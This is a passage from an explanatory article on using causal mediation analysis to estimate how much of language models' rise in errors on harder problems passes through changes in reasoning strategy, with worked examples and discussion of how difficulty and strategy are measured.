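# Mediation analysis of reasoning strategies and errors in language models

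## What does it mean for a strategy to mediate the effect of difficulty on errors?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods that divide the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not. Social scientists and epidemiologists developed most of these methods. Language models get more answers wrong on harder problems, and they also approach harder problems differently. Researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in errors comes from the change in approach and how much would have happened without it.

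Arithmetic with long numbers shows why the answer is not obvious. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, gave five small language models multiple-choice problems whose numbers had 2, 4, 8 or 16 digits. Some were multiplications; others asked for sums, comparisons of fractions or the missing term of an equation. One set offered no useful shortcut, so exact calculation was the sensible method throughout. On that set, with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got 1% of the two-digit problems wrong and used a shortcut, such as rounding or estimating, on 7% of them. At four digits it made 24% errors and took shortcuts on 1%. At eight digits the figures were 35% and 37%, and at sixteen 40% and 48%. (The shortcut figures come from GPT-4.1-mini too, which read the written answers and labelled them.)

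Between two and four digits, errors rose by 23 percentage points while shortcuts such as estimating, already rare, became rarer, so longer numbers must cause mistakes even when the model calculates. Between four and eight digits, the model switched from calculating to estimating in about a third of its answers and errors rose by another 11 points, but the switch may not explain all of that increase.

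These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones stay accurate on much harder problems, so which problems count as hard depends on the model. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on their original range of multiplications and began to fail only when multiplying two numbers of about ten digits each.

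### Models, traces and runs

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network learns its strategies, such as how to multiply, during training, and nobody programs them in. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes these strategies as encoded in billions of computations that the developers cannot readily interpret.

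Many models write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text, and a hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one token. A run is one attempt by one model at one problem. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same problem can differ in approach and in answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded at least five runs per model on each of 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, including the traces, whether the answers were correct, and a sample of the hidden states.

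A reasoning strategy is the kind of procedure a model follows in a run. To multiply 47 by 36, it can work digit by digit in columns, or split a factor and add 40 × 36 to 7 × 36. For 49 × 51, it can round and then correct, since the product equals 50² − 1. Researchers usually read the strategy from the trace, but the trace may not contain all the work. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, while even the most capable models fail at five-digit ones under that restriction. The three-digit answers come with no text that shows the strategy, so researchers would have to look at the activations to identify it.

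### Three variables and three arrows

The problem's difficulty is called the treatment, X, because it is the variable whose effect we want to explain. It is 0 for an easy problem and 1 for a hard one. The strategy is the mediator, M, which here is 0 for systematic calculation and 1 for a shortcut. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. This graph has arrows from X to M, from M to Y, and directly from X to Y.

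The arrow from difficulty to strategy has some support outside arithmetic. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses keywords in the traces to count how often three openly available models switch strategy. All three switch more often per 1,000 tokens as the problems get harder. GLM 5.1's rate rises from 1.04 at the lowest difficulty level to 3.00 at the highest. The arrow from strategy to error means that a model picks the wrong option by estimating when it would have picked the right one by calculating.

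The direct effect of difficulty on errors is easiest to see when the strategy stays the same. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 64 for two eight-digit numbers. Balter and colleagues consider a simple model in which each elementary operation fails independently with probability p, so an answer that requires N operations is correct with probability (1 − p)^N. If we count only the digit products and set p to 1% for illustration, the error rate rises from 15% to 47% with the same method.

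The direct effect of difficulty on errors is any effect that does not pass through M as recorded. If M records only whether the model calculated or used a shortcut, then the effect of switching from columns to decomposition on hard problems counts as direct, although most people would call that switch a change of strategy.

### Potential outcomes

A claim about mediation is partly about runs that never took place, so it needs notation for them. M(x) is the strategy a run would use if the difficulty were x. Y(x, m) is the result the run would have if the difficulty were x and the strategy were m, whatever caused it to use that strategy. For example, M(1) = 1 means that the run takes a shortcut on the hard version of a problem, and Y(1, 0) = 0 means that it would get the hard version right if it calculated.

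Suppose two runs, A and B, both calculate on the easy version and get it right, and both take a shortcut on the hard version and get it wrong. If A had calculated on the hard version, it would have been right, so Y(1, 0) = 0. B would have made a carrying error and still been wrong, so Y(1, 0) = 1. The two runs have identical records, but the change of strategy affected whether the answer was right only in A.

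Separating the direct and indirect effects requires Y(1, M(0)), the result on the hard version with the strategy used on the easy one. Researchers can reset a language model, unlike a patient, and give it both versions of a problem. With randomness switched off, as in *SenseMath*, this gives M(0), M(1), Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)), but it does not give Y(1, M(0)) when the strategy changes between versions.

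Finding Y(1, 0) for such a run requires an intervention, which means setting the strategy regardless of what the run would otherwise have done. An observational study compares runs that happened to use a shortcut with those that did not. The two methods can even give effects in opposite directions. In the figures above, from four digits upwards, more shortcuts went with more errors. Zhuang and colleagues also tried prompting models to use easy calculations, intuition and estimation. On the eight-digit problems without a useful shortcut, this prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's use of shortcuts from 37% to 78%, but its errors fell from 35% to 17%. With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the same prompt raised shortcut use on four-digit problems from 25% to 88%, and errors rose from 35% to 47%.

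A prompt meant to set a strategy can also change other things, though. Another prompt in the same experiment forbade shortcuts and demanded every computation digit by digit. At four digits, GPT-4.1-mini rarely took shortcuts even without this prompt (1%, compared with 0% with it), but the prompt reduced its errors from 24% to 10%. The wording must have changed something besides the labelled strategy, perhaps how carefully the model wrote out its calculations. At eight digits, errors under this prompt rose to 71%, which may be due more to the 512-token limit on every answer than to poor calculation. Zhuang and colleagues report that the limit cut off many of the openly available models' answers under this prompt.

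### Moderation and confounding

Moderation, which is easy to confuse with mediation, means that a strategy's effect on errors varies with difficulty. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 30% of its runs, on easy and hard problems alike, and a shortcut raises the chance of an error by 5 percentage points on an easy problem and 40 on a hard one. Shortcuts then add 1.5 percentage points to the error rate on easy problems and 12 on hard ones. The strategy still doesn't mediate the effect of difficulty, because difficulty doesn't change how often the model takes shortcuts, so there is no arrow from X to M. Moderation and mediation can occur together, as when a model takes more shortcuts on hard problems and each shortcut also raises the chance of an error by more.

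*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) contains a likely case of moderation. The outcome is whether an error that the researchers planted in the written reasoning carries over into the final answer, rather than the plain error rate. Errors planted in each of five ways carried over more often on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of demanding reasoning tasks, than on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to how difficult the tasks are for the model, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

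Confounding is the more serious problem. A mediator-outcome confounder influences both the strategy and the error, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other. For example, a model that understands a topic poorly may guess at problems on that topic, but it would also get them wrong with any other strategy. Comparing runs on the same problem removes confounders that belong to the problem, but not those that arise earlier in the run. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports regressions of this type, in which mid-trace changes of strategy are rare and generally go with less accurate answers. A run that has already gone wrong may both change strategy and end in a wrong answer, in which case the change is a symptom of the failure rather than a cause. Analyses of recorded runs have to rule out such confounders with an assumption called sequential ignorability.

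### What the split is good for

The part of the effect that passes through the strategy is the indirect effect, and the remainder is the direct effect. If the indirect effect is large, getting the model to approach hard problems as it approaches easy ones should reduce errors. This change would fix runs like A. If nearly all of the effect is direct, the same change would achieve little, because the model makes its mistakes in the calculation itself, as in run B. Access to a calculator would then help more than a different approach.

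The invented example with 30% shortcuts at every difficulty is an exception to this rule. The whole effect of difficulty is direct, but banning shortcuts would still lower the error rate on hard problems by 12 points. When the direct effect is large, restoring the mix of strategies the model uses on easy problems is unlikely to help much, but some other mix might.

### Recorded runs and interventions

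Some of the evidence comes from recorded runs. Researchers label the strategy in each run and fit regressions to estimate the arrows of the graph. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) does this for 80,532 instances of reasoning, with correctness as the outcome. Its treatment is fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) rather than difficulty, and its mediator is the mixing of languages within a trace. Recorded runs are easy to collect and show strategies as models actually use them, but researchers can never fully rule out confounders. Gjølbye and colleagues used the shape of the path that hidden states follow as their outcome, rather than the error rate. They found that a stronger link between difficulty and that shape accompanies shifts in strategy. They call this finding descriptive because they measured both the link and the shifts on the same traces.

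The other source is intervention on the model, through its prompt, written reasoning, weights or activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an intact prompt and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied in from the intact run. The resulting change in the output measures the indirect effect through that component. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes these steps as causal mediation analysis, with the corruption of the prompt as the treatment and the probability of a particular output as the outcome.

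Interventions seldom change the strategy alone, as the digit-by-digit prompt showed. Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons to the weights of two Qwen models, each meant to push the model towards one way of multiplying. In the smaller model, 114 answers changed between right and wrong, and 113 of those went from right to wrong. In the larger model, 117 of 121 did. The strategies themselves may not have caused these errors, because an add-on that taught only the format of a reasoning trace, with no particular method of multiplying, also did far more harm than good.

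### Where the method comes from

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis around 1920. He drew variables as a diagram of arrows, gave each arrow a coefficient from a linear equation, and multiplied the coefficients along a path to get the effect it transmits. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, distinguished mediators from moderators and gave psychologists a procedure for testing mediation. They regressed the outcome on the treatment, the mediator on the treatment, and the outcome on both, then checked whether the treatment's coefficient shrank in the last regression. This procedure suits linear relations without moderation, so it is a poor fit for errors, which either occur or do not. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects through counterfactuals.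 Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, combined this approach with path diagrams and extended it to nonlinear models. His example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Holding aspirin fixed isolates the drug's direct effect, but no variable can be held fixed to isolate the indirect effect. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it, which is Y(0, M(1)) in the notation above. Vig and colleagues applied the framework to language models in 2020.

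## How are direct and indirect effects defined?

Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 20% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and calculates systematically on the rest. On easy problems, it gets 5% wrong when it calculates and 15% wrong when it takes a shortcut. On hard problems, these error rates are 20% and 60%. For now, we assume that the choice of strategy causes the difference in error rates at each difficulty, so a run forced to switch strategies would have the error rate of its new strategy.

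The error rate on easy problems is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, and on hard problems it is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%. The total effect of difficulty is the difference, 37 percentage points. In symbols, it is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(x) is the result at difficulty x when the strategy can change with difficulty, and E is the average over all runs.

### Direct effects

One way to take the strategy out of the comparison is to force every run to use the same one. The controlled direct effect is the effect of difficulty on errors under that restriction:

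CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The direct effect is 20 − 5 = 15 points if every run calculates and 60 − 15 = 45 points if every run takes a shortcut. Both numbers are useful to someone who plans to restrict the model to one strategy. But the model normally uses a mix of strategies, so neither number measures how much of the 37 points is direct.

The natural direct effect lets each run keep the strategy it would have used on the easy version of the problem:

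NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

On hard problems, 80% of runs would then calculate and 20% would take a shortcut, which gives an error rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The natural direct effect is 28 − 7 = 21 points. Averaging the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model uses each strategy on easy problems, also gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21 points.

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive, because someone prescribes the mediator's value, and calls the natural effect descriptive. As an example of the natural effect, he cites an American court ruling on employment discrimination, where the question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. He argues that natural effects have practical uses because they predict what happens when someone disables one causal path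 without fixing any variable. For example, developers might train the model above to choose its strategy as if every problem were easy. It would still take some shortcuts, and it would get 28% of hard problems wrong instead of 44%.

### Indirect effects

For the indirect effect, difficulty stays fixed and the strategy changes as if difficulty had risen. Difficulty can stay fixed at either level, so there are two versions:

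Total NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

Pure NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The pure version needs one more error rate, for easy problems on which the model uses its hard-problem mix of strategies. That is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%. All the natural effects are differences between two cells of this table:

| | Strategies as on easy problems (20% shortcuts) | Strategies as on hard problems (60% shortcuts) |
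|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 7% | 11% |
| Hard problems | 28% | 44% |

The total indirect effect is the difference across the bottom row, 44 − 28 = 16 points. The pure indirect effect is the difference across the top row, 11 − 7 = 4 points. The natural direct effect is the difference down the left-hand column.

The definitions also apply to single runs. In the previous section's example, run A failed on the hard version only because it switched to a shortcut, so its direct effect is 0 and its total indirect effect is 1. Run B would have failed even without the shortcut, so its direct effect is 1 and its total indirect effect is 0.

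The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect. The proof starts from the fact that forcing a run to use the strategy it would have chosen anyway changes nothing, so Y(1) = Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0) = Y(0, M(0)). Then we subtract and add the same term, Y(1, M(0)):

Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Averaged over runs, the first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the natural direct effect. Here they are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The proof doesn't assume that the variables are linearly related or that there are no confounders.

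In *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect*, Gao, Li and Luo (2020) give this split and a second one, which subtracts and adds Y(0, M(1)) instead. The second split follows the table along the top row and then down the right-hand column. It therefore pairs the pure indirect effect of 4 points with a larger direct effect of 44 − 11 = 33 points, which they call the total direct effect.

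### Why a controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect

Researchers can isolate the direct effect by fixing the strategy, as with aspirin in Pearl's example. They can't isolate the indirect effect in the same way, because there is no variable on the direct path to fix. Holding difficulty constant would stop the direct effect, but it would also stop difficulty from changing the strategy, which would remove the indirect effect.

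A researcher could hold difficulty constant, force every run to calculate, and then repeat the experiment with every run forced to take a shortcut. The error rate would be higher with shortcuts, by 10 percentage points on easy problems and 40 on hard ones. These increases are the effect of strategy on errors, and they would be just as large in a model that never changed its strategy in response to difficulty. To get an indirect effect of difficulty, we multiply each increase by the change that difficulty produces in the use of shortcuts, which is 40 percentage points. The two natural indirect effects are therefore 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points.

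The total effect minus the controlled direct effect can't always be read as an indirect effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that this difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when the treatment and the mediator interact. In the example, it is 37 − 15 = 22 points or 37 − 45 = −8 points, depending on the strategy everyone has to use.

In the previous section's moderation example, shortcuts added 1.5 points to the error rate on easy problems and 12 on hard ones. Subtracting the controlled direct effect under calculation therefore leaves 10.5 points, even though difficulty doesn't change the strategy. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, apply the test that an indirect effect should be zero if, for each individual, either the treatment doesn't change the mediator or the mediator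 doesn't change the outcome. The 10.5-point remainder fails this test, whereas natural indirect effects always pass it.

*Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* divides the remainder by the total effect and calls the result the proportion eliminated. For our model this is 22/37, so 59% of the gap between easy and hard problems would disappear if every run calculated.

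### Interaction between difficulty and strategy

The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect add up to 21 + 4 = 25 points, which is 12 short of the total effect. The rest comes from the interaction between difficulty and shortcuts. A shortcut raises the chance of an error by 10 points on an easy problem and 40 on a hard one, a difference of 30 points. Difficulty raises the use of shortcuts by 40 percentage points, so the interaction adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

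These errors occur only if the model switches to a shortcut and the problem is also hard, so we could count them under either path. The total indirect effect includes them, but if we use the pure indirect effect instead, we count them in the direct effect, which grows from 21 to 33.

VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, avoids the choice by dividing the total effect into four parts. With calculation as the reference strategy, the parts in our example are:

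- 15 points that involve neither mediation nor interaction, which is the controlled direct effect under calculation;
- 6 points of interaction alone, because the model takes shortcuts on 20% of problems even when they are easy, and those shortcuts do 30 points more harm on hard ones;
- 12 points that need both mediation and interaction;
- 4 points of mediation alone, which is the pure indirect effect.

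With the shortcut as the reference strategy, the 15 and 6 points become 45 and −24, while the 12 and 4 stay the same, so the mediated parts don't depend on the reference. The natural direct effect of 21, also called the pure direct effect, includes the 6 points of interaction with shortcuts the model was already taking. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) describes pure effects as those that pick up no interaction, which is right for the 4 points but not for the 21.

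Interaction between a treatment and a mediator can account for the treatment's whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and the pure indirect effect is zero because the activated protein does nothing without the drug. The total indirect effect equals the drug's entire effect.

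### The proportion mediated

The proportion mediated is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. For our model, it is 43% (16/37) with the total form of the indirect effect and 11% (4/37) with the pure form. Restoring the mix of strategies used on easy problems would prevent 16 of the 44 errors in every 100 hard problems, but someone who read only the 11% might conclude that the choice of strategy hardly matters.

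A paper therefore has to state which form it uses. The name "natural indirect effect" is not enough, because Pearl uses it for the pure form, Chen and Lin for the total form, and Gao and colleagues for both. The total form suits the question of how many errors on hard problems come from the change of strategy. The pure form answers the less pressing question of how many more easy problems the model would get wrong if it approached them as it approaches hard ones.

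Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, often use the pure form. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) use it to study gender bias. In one experiment, the treatment replaces "nurse" with "man" in a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and the outcome is the probability that the model continues with "he" divided by the probability that it continues with "she". To measure the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set one or more internal components to the values they would have had with "man".

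Researchers found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the direct effect and the indirect effect through attention heads (components that carry information between words) added up approximately to the total effect. They explain that this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model and happens only if interaction is close to zero. We can't expect the same of reasoning strategies, because they may well do more harm on harder problems.

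Activation patching can give either the total or the pure indirect effect, depending on which run receives the copied activations. If corrupting the prompt is the treatment, copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted run produces Y(1, M(0)). Comparing this with the ordinary corrupted run gives the total indirect effect. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the intact run, and comparing the result with the ordinary intact run, gives the pure indirect effect.

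### The mediation formula

Researchers can observe the error rates of 7% and 44%, but not the 28%, because it belongs to hard problems on which each run uses its easy-version strategy. Pearl worked out when it can be calculated from recorded runs, and the result is now called the mediation formula. Let C stand for the recorded covariates, such as the topic of the problem, and let c be one set of their values.

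The derivation begins by sorting the runs with covariates c according to the strategy they would use on the easy version, and averaging over the groups:

E[Y(1, M(0)) | c] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, c] × P(M(0) = m | c)

This is a weighted average and requires no assumptions. The next step drops the condition M(0) = m from the first factor, which leaves E[Y(1, m) | c]. This step requires cross-world independence, the assumption that, given the covariates, a run's strategy on the easy version carries no information about how the run would perform on the hard version under either strategy.

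The last step replaces the potential outcomes with recorded quantities. If difficulty is as good as randomly assigned given the covariates, then P(M(0) = m | c) is simply the share of runs on easy problems that use strategy m. If the strategy is also as good as random among runs with the same difficulty and covariates, then E[Y(1, m) | c] is the recorded error rate on hard problems among runs that use m. Together these two conditions make up sequential ignorability. Averaging over the covariates gives:

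E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ꜀ Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m, c] × P(M = m | X = 0, c) × P(c)

The formula combines error rates from hard problems with strategy frequencies from easy ones. Without covariates, it gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. Swapping the two difficulty levels gives E[Y(0, M(1))], the 11% needed for the pure indirect effect. With many covariates, some combinations of values will have few or no runs, so researchers estimate the error rates and frequencies by regression.

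Another condition, consistency, requires that a run recorded with strategy m at difficulty x has the result Y(x, m). This may not hold when one strategy label covers several procedures. For example, if "shortcut" includes both careful rounding and blind guessing, the error rate under a forced shortcut depends on which one the run would use.

Positivity requires that the records contain enough runs to estimate every error rate the formula uses. If a model never took shortcuts on easy problems, we could not estimate its error rate when it does, so we could not calculate the pure indirect effect. We could still calculate the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect, because neither uses that error rate.

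Researchers choose the problems, so they can randomise their difficulty. VanderWeele (2016) stresses in *Mediation Analysis* that randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator, and that confounders of the mediator and the outcome can distort the results. He adds that the treatment must not affect any of these confounders. Cross-world independence is even harder to defend, since no experiment can show it to be false. Chen and Lin compare natural effects with interventional and separable effects, which avoid this assumption but do not necessarily measure mediation without further assumptions.

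### Effects with opposite signs

Difficulty can raise errors along one path and lower them along the other. Suppose our model instead took shortcuts on 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, perhaps because it works more carefully when a problem looks hard. With the same four error rates as before, errors would rise from 11% on easy problems to 28% on hard ones, a total effect of 17 points. If the model took shortcuts on 60% of hard problems too, it would get 44% of them wrong. The natural direct effect is therefore 33 points and the total indirect effect is −16 points, so the proportion mediated is −94%. The pure indirect effect is −4 points, which gives a proportion of −24%. The change of strategy prevents errors here, so we can't read either percentage as a share of the total effect.

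GPT-4.1-mini may be a real case, since it took fewer shortcuts on four-digit problems (1%) than on two-digit ones (7%) but made more errors. If its shortcuts cause errors, the indirect effect is probably negative. If the labels are correct, at most 8% of the answers can have changed strategy, so the indirect effect can't exceed 8 percentage points in either direction.

The proportion exceeds 100% when the direct effect lowers errors and the indirect effect raises them by more. For example, a model might check its answers more thoroughly on hard problems, with the checking not included in M. On easy problems, it gets 10% wrong when it calculates and 50% wrong when it takes a shortcut. On hard problems, the extra checking reduces these rates to 6% and 46%. If shortcuts rise from 20% on easy problems to 70% on hard ones, errors rise from 18% to 34%. The direct effect is −4 points and the indirect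 effect is 20 points, so the proportion mediated is 20/16, or 125%.

In research on people, for example, *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* estimates an indirect effect of −0.22 through one set of brain connections, a direct effect of 0.03 and a total effect of −0.19. The reported proportion mediated is 119%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 428%. The interval for the direct effect runs from −0.21 to 0.26, so the opposite signs of the direct and indirect effects may be noise.

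Two mediators can also cancel each other out. In *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, a study of how awareness of AI disruption relates to competence in design innovation, one mediator accounts for 26.8% of the total effect and another for −25.5%, and their sum is indistinguishable from zero. The same could happen if hard problems made a language model both estimate more and double-check more, and a single strategy label covered both.

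Because of such cases, *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign. Even then, the proportion is unstable unless the sample is large, according to the paper that describes the package. Reporting the effects in percentage points avoids both problems.

An unexpected sign can also come from confounding. VanderWeele describes a randomised trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression and also led more patients to take antidepressants. A simple regression made it look as if the antidepressants increased depression, so the indirect effect appeared harmful and the direct effect exceeded the total. This probably happened because the patients who took the drugs were in more difficult circumstances to begin with. Shortcuts that a model takes mainly in runs that are already failing could look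 harmful for the same reason.

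## How are difficulty and strategy measured?

The examples so far assumed we know which problems are hard and which runs take shortcuts. Researchers have to measure both, and the measures they choose affect how much of the rise in errors appears to pass through the strategy.

### Dials, labels and scores

The simplest measure of difficulty is a feature of the problem that the experimenter can vary. In *SenseMath* this is the number of digits, and in SATBench, a collection of logic puzzles, it is the number of clauses, or conditions that must all hold. Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 of these puzzles, with between 4 and 45 clauses. The experimenter sets this feature before any model attempts the problem, so the models' errors can't influence it.

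Most collections of problems have no adjustable parameter that controls difficulty, so researchers often rely on human labels. MATH, a collection of competition problems, has difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Labels work for any kind of problem, but they reflect what people find hard, which may not be what models find hard.

Researchers can also estimate difficulty from how often models succeed. A common tool is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests. It gives each language model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b:

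P(correct) = sigmoid(θ − b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Gjølbye and colleagues used a formula that predicts a model's success rate from its ability and the problem's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is predicted to succeed half the time. They fitted the formula to repeated runs of 32 models, separately for programming, mathematics and logic. On the programming scale, OpenAI's o4-mini has an ability of 2.60 and the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has −3.28. For a problem of difficulty 0, the formula therefore predicts success rates of 93% and 4%.

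These scores agree only moderately with the other measures, so a problem that counts as hard on one measure may count as easy on another. Their Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, is 0.56 with the number of clauses and 0.42 with the MATH levels.

The scores also reflect anything that makes the marking program count an answer as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest ability of all 32 models in programming and logic, yet it ranks below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics. The program looks for a final answer in a particular format, so formatting failures may explain part of this. No model ever solved 43 of the 500 programming problems or 30 of the 500 mathematics problems. Success rates can't be used to rank these problems by difficulty, so the scores at the top of the scale depend on a convention.

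### Circular scores

A difficulty score based on success rates is circular if it includes the errors of the model under study. Suppose other models find two problems equally hard, but the studied model takes a bad shortcut on one of them and fails every run. Those failures raise that problem's difficulty score, so the analysis attributes them partly to difficulty, although the shortcut caused them. Including the errors adds an arrow to the causal graph from the errors back to difficulty, the treatment. In the extreme case, where the score is the studied model's own success rate, difficulty predicts each problem's error rate perfectly, whatever the real causes were.

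The remedy is leave-one-out scoring, which estimates difficulty from every model except the one under study. Gjølbye and colleagues removed each of the 32 models in turn and refitted the scores. Every new ranking correlated with the full one at 0.99 or higher, so one model makes little difference in a pool of this size. But ten of the 32 are Qwen models or descend from one, and if they share weaknesses, the score will still reflect those weaknesses after one of them is left out. Leaving out the whole family would be safer.

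### What "harder" changes

A problem can be made harder in several ways. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles made of equations such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, followed by a question such as A = ?. Its five levels of complexity vary the number of calculation steps, the number of variables that depend on a later equation, and the number of irrelevant equations. Level 4 differs from level 3 only by one irrelevant equation. Level 5 differs from level 3 by both an extra step and an extra variable that depends on a later equation, so either could explain any rise in errors between those two levels.

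Each way of making a problem harder may affect the model's strategy differently, which matters for mediation. An extra step might lengthen the calculation without changing the method, while an irrelevant equation might lead the model to guess which equations it needs. If a difficulty measure mixes such changes in unknown proportions, the indirect effect is an average over that mixture, and a study with a different mixture would get a different estimate. Human labels and Rasch scores nearly always have this limitation. Problems with different labels also differ in topic and wording, which can confound the comparison. Varying a single feature, such as the number of digits or clauses, supports a narrower but clear claim.

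### Do models use their internal difficulty signals?

Difficulty can change a model's strategy only if something inside the model responds to it. Researchers look for this response with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a hidden state. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that, across 60 models, hidden states encode human difficulty labels more strongly than they encode difficulty estimates derived from language models. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates difficulty from the hidden states a model produces while it answers. This estimate can help decide how much computation to spend, but it would make a poor treatment variable because those states already reflect the strategy the model is following.

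A probe can find information that the model never uses, so some researchers also intervened on the model's activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, researchers steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding a multiple of the difficulty direction to its activations. Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems and shortened the answers, while steering towards "harder" did the opposite. Steering towards "easier" also changed the model's strategy, making it write code more often. The treatment was the internal signal, since the problems stayed the same, and accuracy was an outcome. The gain in accuracy may or may not have come from the code.

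Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on human difficulty labels and picked out attention heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that responded differently to easy and hard problems. Doubling the output of four "hard" heads and cutting that of four "easy" heads to a tenth raised the probe's estimate for level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. Doing the reverse lowered it to 1.6. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had chosen the heads by their effect on the same probe.

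Lee and colleagues then used fresh problems and a separately trained probe, and the results were mixed. When they tried to lower the probe's difficulty estimate, the chosen heads in Qwen shifted it by −0.135, but randomly chosen heads shifted it by −0.370. In a DeepSeek model, the chosen heads lowered it far more than random ones did (−0.653 against −0.073). But when they tried to raise the estimate in that model, the chosen heads moved it by only 0.379, while heads with similar activation sizes moved it by 0.833. The interventions also changed answer length, but not consistently. Raising the signal shortened Qwen's answers to easier problems by up to 15% and lengthened a Llama model's answers by an average of 267 tokens. They measured the probe's estimates and answer length, not errors, so the study can't show that a model's sense of difficulty causes mistakes.

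Gjølbye and colleagues steered another small model along its difficulty direction and measured the shape of its hidden-state path. Steering along this direction had no more effect on the shape than steering along random directions. The evidence that an internal difficulty signal affects errors therefore comes mainly from one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Reading the strategy from the trace

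People can read traces and label the strategy, but researchers with thousands of long traces usually use a language model instead. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small models sort each sentence of their programming traces into one of six categories, including changes of strategy, self-correction and verification, and took the majority label. They withheld the difficulty score, the name of the model that wrote the trace and whether the answer was right. This reduces the risk of biased labels, although a trace full of failed attempts still suggests that the problem was hard.

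The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether correcting an error counted as changing strategy. Two judges who each mislabel 10% of runs independently would have a kappa of 0.64 if there were two equally common strategies. But judges can make the same mistakes, which raises kappa without making the labels more accurate.

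Features of the text are easier to measure. A keyword count gives the same result every time, but a phrase such as "let me try another approach" may be only a habit of style. Trace length is even easier to record, but it depends on the amount of work as well as the strategy. For example, column multiplication takes more tokens for longer numbers even though the method is the same.

### Reading the strategy from hidden states

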